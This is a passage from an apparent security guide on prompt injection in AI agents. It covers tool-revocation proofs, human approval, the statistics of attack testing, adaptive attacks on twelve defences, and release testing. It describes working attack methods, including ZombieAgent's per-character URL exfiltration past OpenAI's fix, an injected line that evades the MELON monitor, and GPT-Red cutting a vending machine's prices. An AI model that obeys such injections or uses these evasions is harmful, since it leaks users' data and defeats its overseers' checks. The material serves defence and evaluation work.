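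Under this definition, an injection that makes the assistant send the calendar is acceptable, because a genuine meeting request would have the same effect. An injection that makes it also send a password reset code is a leak, because no meeting request would reveal the code. The definition does not measure how much the attacker learns, so if an assistant is supposed to tell outsiders whether they have guessed a secret correctly, it still counts as relatively secure even when an injection makes it reveal the whole secret at once.

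The theorem guarantees relative security for every plan, whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction. In the proof, the monitor silently blocks every injected call, so the attacker sees nothing, while the reference agent waits. All other steps are the same for both agents. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked the theorem.

Its main condition is that each instruction the model obeys, even if there are several, leads to a single tool call and cannot run a longer program or change the agent's stored data. Without this condition, an injection could copy the account number into a variable that the plan later sends through a permitted tool. Dongol shows that revoking tools is still enough if such programs run in a sandbox that discards whatever they write and the monitor also controls what they read.

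The theorem also assumes that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It therefore excludes an instruction to act only if the user's balance exceeds €10,000, because the model would have to check private data before deciding whether to obey. The basic guarantee covers the content and order of messages but not their timing, and it assumes that the attacker cannot see refused calls. It does not cover agents that choose each step as they go, or attacks that cause harm without leaking data, such as the shop's refund fraud.

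The rule also prevents an assistant from answering the email it has just read. Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to read a supplier's message and reply. An injection in the message could call the sending tool, so the monitor revokes that tool when the assistant reads the message, which also blocks the planned reply. The theorem doesn't capture this loss, because the reference agent cannot reply either. Dongol points out that a monitor that refused every call would also satisfy the theorem, so the team has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

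Revoking the tool later would leave time for an injected call. Giving it back in the same session is also unsafe because the malicious email is still in the model's input. A fresh session can have the tool again if nothing from the email carries over. If the old session passes on a finished reply, the attacker may have influenced its text. The rule therefore suits an assistant that summarises mail much better than one that answers it.

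### Asking a person

A person's approval can let the assistant reply after reading outside text, but the protection depends heavily on what the person approves. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves the use of the sending tool. An injected call then sends private data first and uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the real reply. If the user instead approves the exact recipient and text, only that message can be sent. An attacker who can measure timing may still learn whether the private data matches the approved text, but that is a much smaller leak.

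The program must also check that a person gave the approval. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. A click could start any of nine built-in tasks, but the assistant did not check whether the user had made the click. Another browser extension could forge a click and make the assistant read the user's mail. Approval for a payment would be safer on a separate device that the browser cannot control.

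Reviewers also get used to approving requests. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says that human-in-the-loop oversight fails quickly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue and automation bias as the characteristic weaknesses of systems with a human reviewer. Neither source reports how often reviewers miss attacks.

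The best response is to require approval less often. The sales team's mail assistant sends about 300 messages a day, nearly all to existing customers. If employees had to approve every message, they would soon stop reading them. If they had to approve only messages to new recipients or with attachments from confidential folders, they might get nine requests a day. An employee who rarely sees a request is more likely to notice that the address is unfamiliar. The other messages still need a limit that doesn't depend on human review, such as a ban on sending one customer's data to another.

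### The case against redesign

An analyst can write a temporary filter in an hour, while a redesign that separates two models and sets policies for every tool may take weeks. The filter gives some protection in the meantime, but if the test has shown that a hijacked agent could do unacceptable harm, the company should also keep the dangerous tool switched off until the redesign is ready. Some changes, such as narrowing an access token's permissions, are quicker than training a classifier.

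Lost function is a more serious objection, because customers may choose a less restricted competitor. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports Zenity's observation that vendors often relax hard technical limits under competitive pressure. Such limits can reliably stop some attacks, but they also block useful work. Zenity sells security for agents, so it has an interest in stricter controls, but CaMeL's lower task completion supports the point that limits reduce function.

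A company can reduce this loss by matching the restrictions to the possible harm. Syed and colleagues propose four risk levels, from work that people can easily check to irreversible harm in areas such as healthcare. They warn against protecting the riskiest systems with safeguards meant for the lowest level. Strict safeguards are also wasteful in low-risk systems. For example, a chatbot that can read only published manuals does not need CaMeL, because it has no private data to reveal even if an attacker fully controls it. A filter for offensive answers may be enough.

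Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* describes a similar scheme from AWS, with four levels of autonomy that run from read-only operations to agents that start work by themselves. The second level requires a person to approve every action. A company can use different levels for different tasks within one application, so that restricting payments does not slow down searches.

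The company running the mail assistant could combine several of these changes. When an employee asks only about internal documents, the assistant keeps all its tools. Once it has read a message from an outside supplier, it can search only that supplier's correspondence, and its answers contain no links or images. It can draft a reply, but the employee must approve the exact text before the mail program sends it. If an attacker took control of the model again, the model could no longer open the payroll file or send the invoices by itself, but it could still give the employee a false delivery date or put something from the supplier's own correspondence into the draft.

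## How can a team tell whether a fix works?

The company running the mail assistant has restricted the assistant's tools, and employees now approve its replies. To check the fix, someone sends the supplier's malicious message to a test copy, and this time the assistant ignores the instruction. The fix may be the reason, but if the attack originally worked one time in three, a single replay would fail two times in three even on the unrepaired system.

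### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The team wants the highest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n for large n. The limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives np ≈ 3, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

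| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit | Attacker's chance over 100 tries at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

If an attack fails in all 300 test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a success. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the limit rises to 1.6%.

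Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong injections got through 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The difference is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack while others resist almost every attempt.

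Testers should count the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds, as well as the share of all attempts that succeed. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a report on a model's testing, describes a test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 2.68% of the attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios.

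In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with the strongest safeguards across 110 scenarios, each attempted ten times. Treating these as 1,100 independent attempts gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.3% on the attack success rate. Counting only the scenarios gives 2.7%, which is the safer figure because attempts at the same scenario have much in common. The headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* came from an earlier result of no successes in 129 scenarios, for which the upper limit is 2.3%.

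### What the limit does not cover

The limit applies only to further attempts of the kind the team tested. Sending one message 3,000 times measures how much the model's behaviour varies on that message, but doesn't show how the model would respond to the same request in Polish.

Results can also differ greatly between entry routes. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, which puts an upper limit of 1.5% on the success rate. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts.

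The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but an attacker who learns from failures can raise it. Gray Swan trained a second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers were testing defences against attacks that were too weak. Most studies used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated methods not adapted to the defence. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one.

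All their methods repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the result, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to write better ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, as OpenAI did for its Atlas browser.
- Search keeps a pool of texts, which one language model rewrites while another scores the results.
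- People try texts by hand. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

| Type of defence | Defences | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that stress the user's task or forbid harm | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | More than 95% success against each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% against MetaSecAlign, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and success in every StruQ case tested |
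| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% against PIGuard, more than 90% against the others |
| Hidden tests | DataSentinel, MELON | 95% against MELON; attackers could redirect the model's task despite DataSentinel |

Most of these defences had originally reported success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, had reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

Attackers can adapt to a defence such as MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. The search method had a 76% success rate without details of this check. When given the details, it added a line telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions when summarising a file, so the second run did not repeat the tool call.

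The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different tasks and attacks. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and could see the score each filter gave a text. But the results show that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a defence will resist other attacks. None of the 12 defences limits an agent's tools the way CaMeL does, so the study does not show that such limits fail.

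Even adaptive tests can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 image-classifier defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively.

### Stronger models and stronger attackers in 2026

Later studies also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though sometimes by a smaller margin. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences on a small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that three recent Claude models stopped nearly all fixed jailbreaks that disguise a request, and that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

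The test also needs to be long enough, because a defence can hold for many rounds before it fails. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), an attacker model tried to extract three secrets from a system prompt, with ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, the five single defences that relied on a model had leaked only partially. All five failed between rounds 39 and 277, usually after a long period in which the attacker made almost no progress.

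Deep and colleagues also tested an output filter that blocked any text copied from the system prompt, and counted no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks. The count may have missed leaks, because the program that counted them also looked for exact text. If the model had written a secret with hyphens between the letters, both the filter and the program would have missed it. The company behind most of the research also sells testing tools.

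In OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite on a selection of their tests, where human participants together broke every scenario and the search method broke 69%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That is real progress against GPT-Red, but a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red never tried.

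Anthropic argues that its coding tests are harsher than real attacks, because real attackers do not know the target system and risk detection if they keep trying. This is a fair point, but an attacker may be able to practise elsewhere. GPT-Red received a description of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and practised on a simulation of it. Its attack then worked on the real machine, where it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

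OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so most deployers will have to use weaker attackers. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier trained attackers found no successful attacks on leading models, so they had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* (2026) describes the same problem with one of them and warns that a failed search is not evidence of robustness. Teams should therefore run their attacker on the unrepaired system first. If it fails there too, its failure against the repaired system is little evidence that the fix works.

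### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

OpenAI fixed a leak in ChatGPT in 2025, and researchers soon found a way around the fix. In the original attack, ShadowLeak, a malicious email made ChatGPT add private data to a web address and open it, which sent the data to the attacker. Radware, the security company that discovered the attack, reported it on 18 June and learned of the fix on 3 September. The fix stopped ChatGPT from changing a web address or adding anything to it.

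On 26 September, Radware reported a second attack, which it describes in *ZombieAgent*. The new email listed ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit. To send the code 5063, ChatGPT opened the address for 5, then those for 0, 6 and 3. Further addresses encoded each character's position, so the attacker could put the characters in order. ChatGPT never changed an address, so it complied with the new rule while leaking the data.

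Radware does not describe OpenAI's tests. The fix would have passed a test that checked only whether ChatGPT still altered addresses. In a better test, testers would have put an invented secret in the mailbox, told the attackers about the new rule, and checked whether the attackers could reconstruct the secret from any of ChatGPT's web requests.

The order of actions mattered as well. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory after accessing a connected service such as Gmail in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then access the service. Radware used this to make an attack persist across chats.

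OpenAI fixed the new flaws on 16 December, 81 days after they were reported. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now refuses to open links from emails, with exceptions such as links in a well-known public index.

Similarly, Google hardened Gemini after researchers at SafeBreach hijacked it through calendar invitations, but one of the researchers later got around the new protections with notifications from messaging apps (The Hacker News' *WhatsApp, Slack Notifications Could Hijack Google Gemini on Android* (2026)).

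### A release test for the refund agent

The online shop has trained a classifier on variants of the malicious message, and its payment program now compares bank accounts before each refund. The shop has also given the agent and the website separate payment credentials and revoked the one they shared. Before it lets the agent send replies and refunds by itself again, the shop tests a copy of the agent with invented customers and no real money.

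| Test | What the shop runs | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, old version | 50 runs | The attack works, so the copy is realistic |
| Original attack, new version | 300 runs | No fraudulent refund, no other customer's data in a reply |
| Variants kept out of the classifier's training | 100 texts, three runs each | The same |
| Adaptive attacks | Two employees for two days, and an automated attacker with 5,000 attempts | The same |
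| Ordinary work | 400 past messages, on both versions | At most four more messages than before need an employee |
| Direct checks | One forbidden request for each rule and credential | The payment service or program rejects each one |

The team judges whether an attack succeeded from the test payment service's records and the text of the replies. The classifier's alerts and the agent's account are not enough. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker model could get a high score just by repeating a phrase many times, so a person should also read any attacks that appear to have succeeded.

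The variants support a weaker conclusion than the number of runs suggests. If all 100 variants fail, the upper limit on the success rate for similar texts is about 3%, even though the shop made 300 runs.

The adaptive attackers know about the classifier and the bank account rule. One employee will probably try to get a refund for an unreturned lamp, which the bank account rule would allow. If an attack works, the shop fixes the weakness and repeats the whole test with new variants, because the old ones may have influenced the fix.

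Without the ordinary messages, an agent that refused every refund would pass the test. The sample should include customers who have changed banks, as in the classifier's training data.

The direct checks do not involve the model, so they need far fewer runs. An employee sends the payment program a refund request with the wrong bank account, and the program should reject it every time. The employee then tries the old credential at each service that used to accept it. Cline skipped this check with its npm token. Each service should reject the old credential and accept the new one at the same moment, because a service that is down would reject both.

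The copy also needs the same settings as the live agent. Anthropic reported that Gray Swan had labelled some earlier tests of Claude models as running "without thinking" when a changed default had switched on their extended reasoning. In the newer tests, a safety classifier sent 95% of the answered requests for Claude Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came through that model. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but those may have been easier to resist because the classifier had chosen which requests to redirect. A team should record which model answered each request.

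### Watch periods and closing the incident

The shop keeps monitoring the agent after release. Microsoft recommends naming an owner for each stage of remediation and setting conditions for escalating the problem.

A watch period is good at revealing false alarms and lost usefulness, because ordinary messages arrive every day. It is much worse at showing that the agent resists attacks, because 2,000 messages could arrive without incident simply because none was malicious. To test resistance, the shop can send a few harmless test injections through its public contact form each week, using an invented customer and an order that the payment program will never refund.

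The watch period should be longer than the time it took to discover the original attack. At the furniture maker, 17 days passed between the forged PDF and the real supplier's complaint, so a two-week watch could have ended before anyone noticed a repeat.

The shop might close the incident when it can answer yes to each of these questions:

- Has the team found the entry point, or protected every plausible one?
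- Has it checked the memory and document collection again since cleaning them?
- Did the version now in service pass the release test?
- Did the watch period meet its criteria?
- Have the temporary rules expired, or has someone replaced them with permanent ones?
- Has the shop sent any required reports and told the affected customers?
- Does every unfinished repair have an owner and a date?

The head of payments should also accept the remaining risk in writing and give the reasons, for example that 300 replays and 5,000 adaptive attempts failed and that the payment service caps refunds at €2,000 a day. If a new attack uses the same weakness, the team should reopen the incident and find out why the test missed it.

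### Testing again after an update

A new model can be better or worse at resisting attacks, and which it is may depend on the attacker. In Anthropic's coding tests, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the older attacker (9.26% of attempts succeeded, versus 2.68%) but better against the stronger one (56.87% versus 90.93%). The stronger attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning and 40.30% without it. The shop should therefore repeat the release test after any change to the model, its settings, the system prompt, the tools or the filter.

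The test attacks need updating too, or the results will look better than they should. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts and broke all 13 models at least once. The organisers plan to update the results every quarter because benchmarks go out of date. When the shop adds new attacks, it should run them on the old version as well. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether a higher success rate comes from the new model or the new attacks.

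If the provider can change the model without notice, the shop can run 50 attacks every night. This would almost certainly detect a rise in the attack success rate to 10%, because all 50 attacks would then fail on only 0.5% of nights (0.9^50). It would miss a rise to 1% on about 60% of nights. If any attack succeeds, the agent goes back to saving drafts until someone finds out why.
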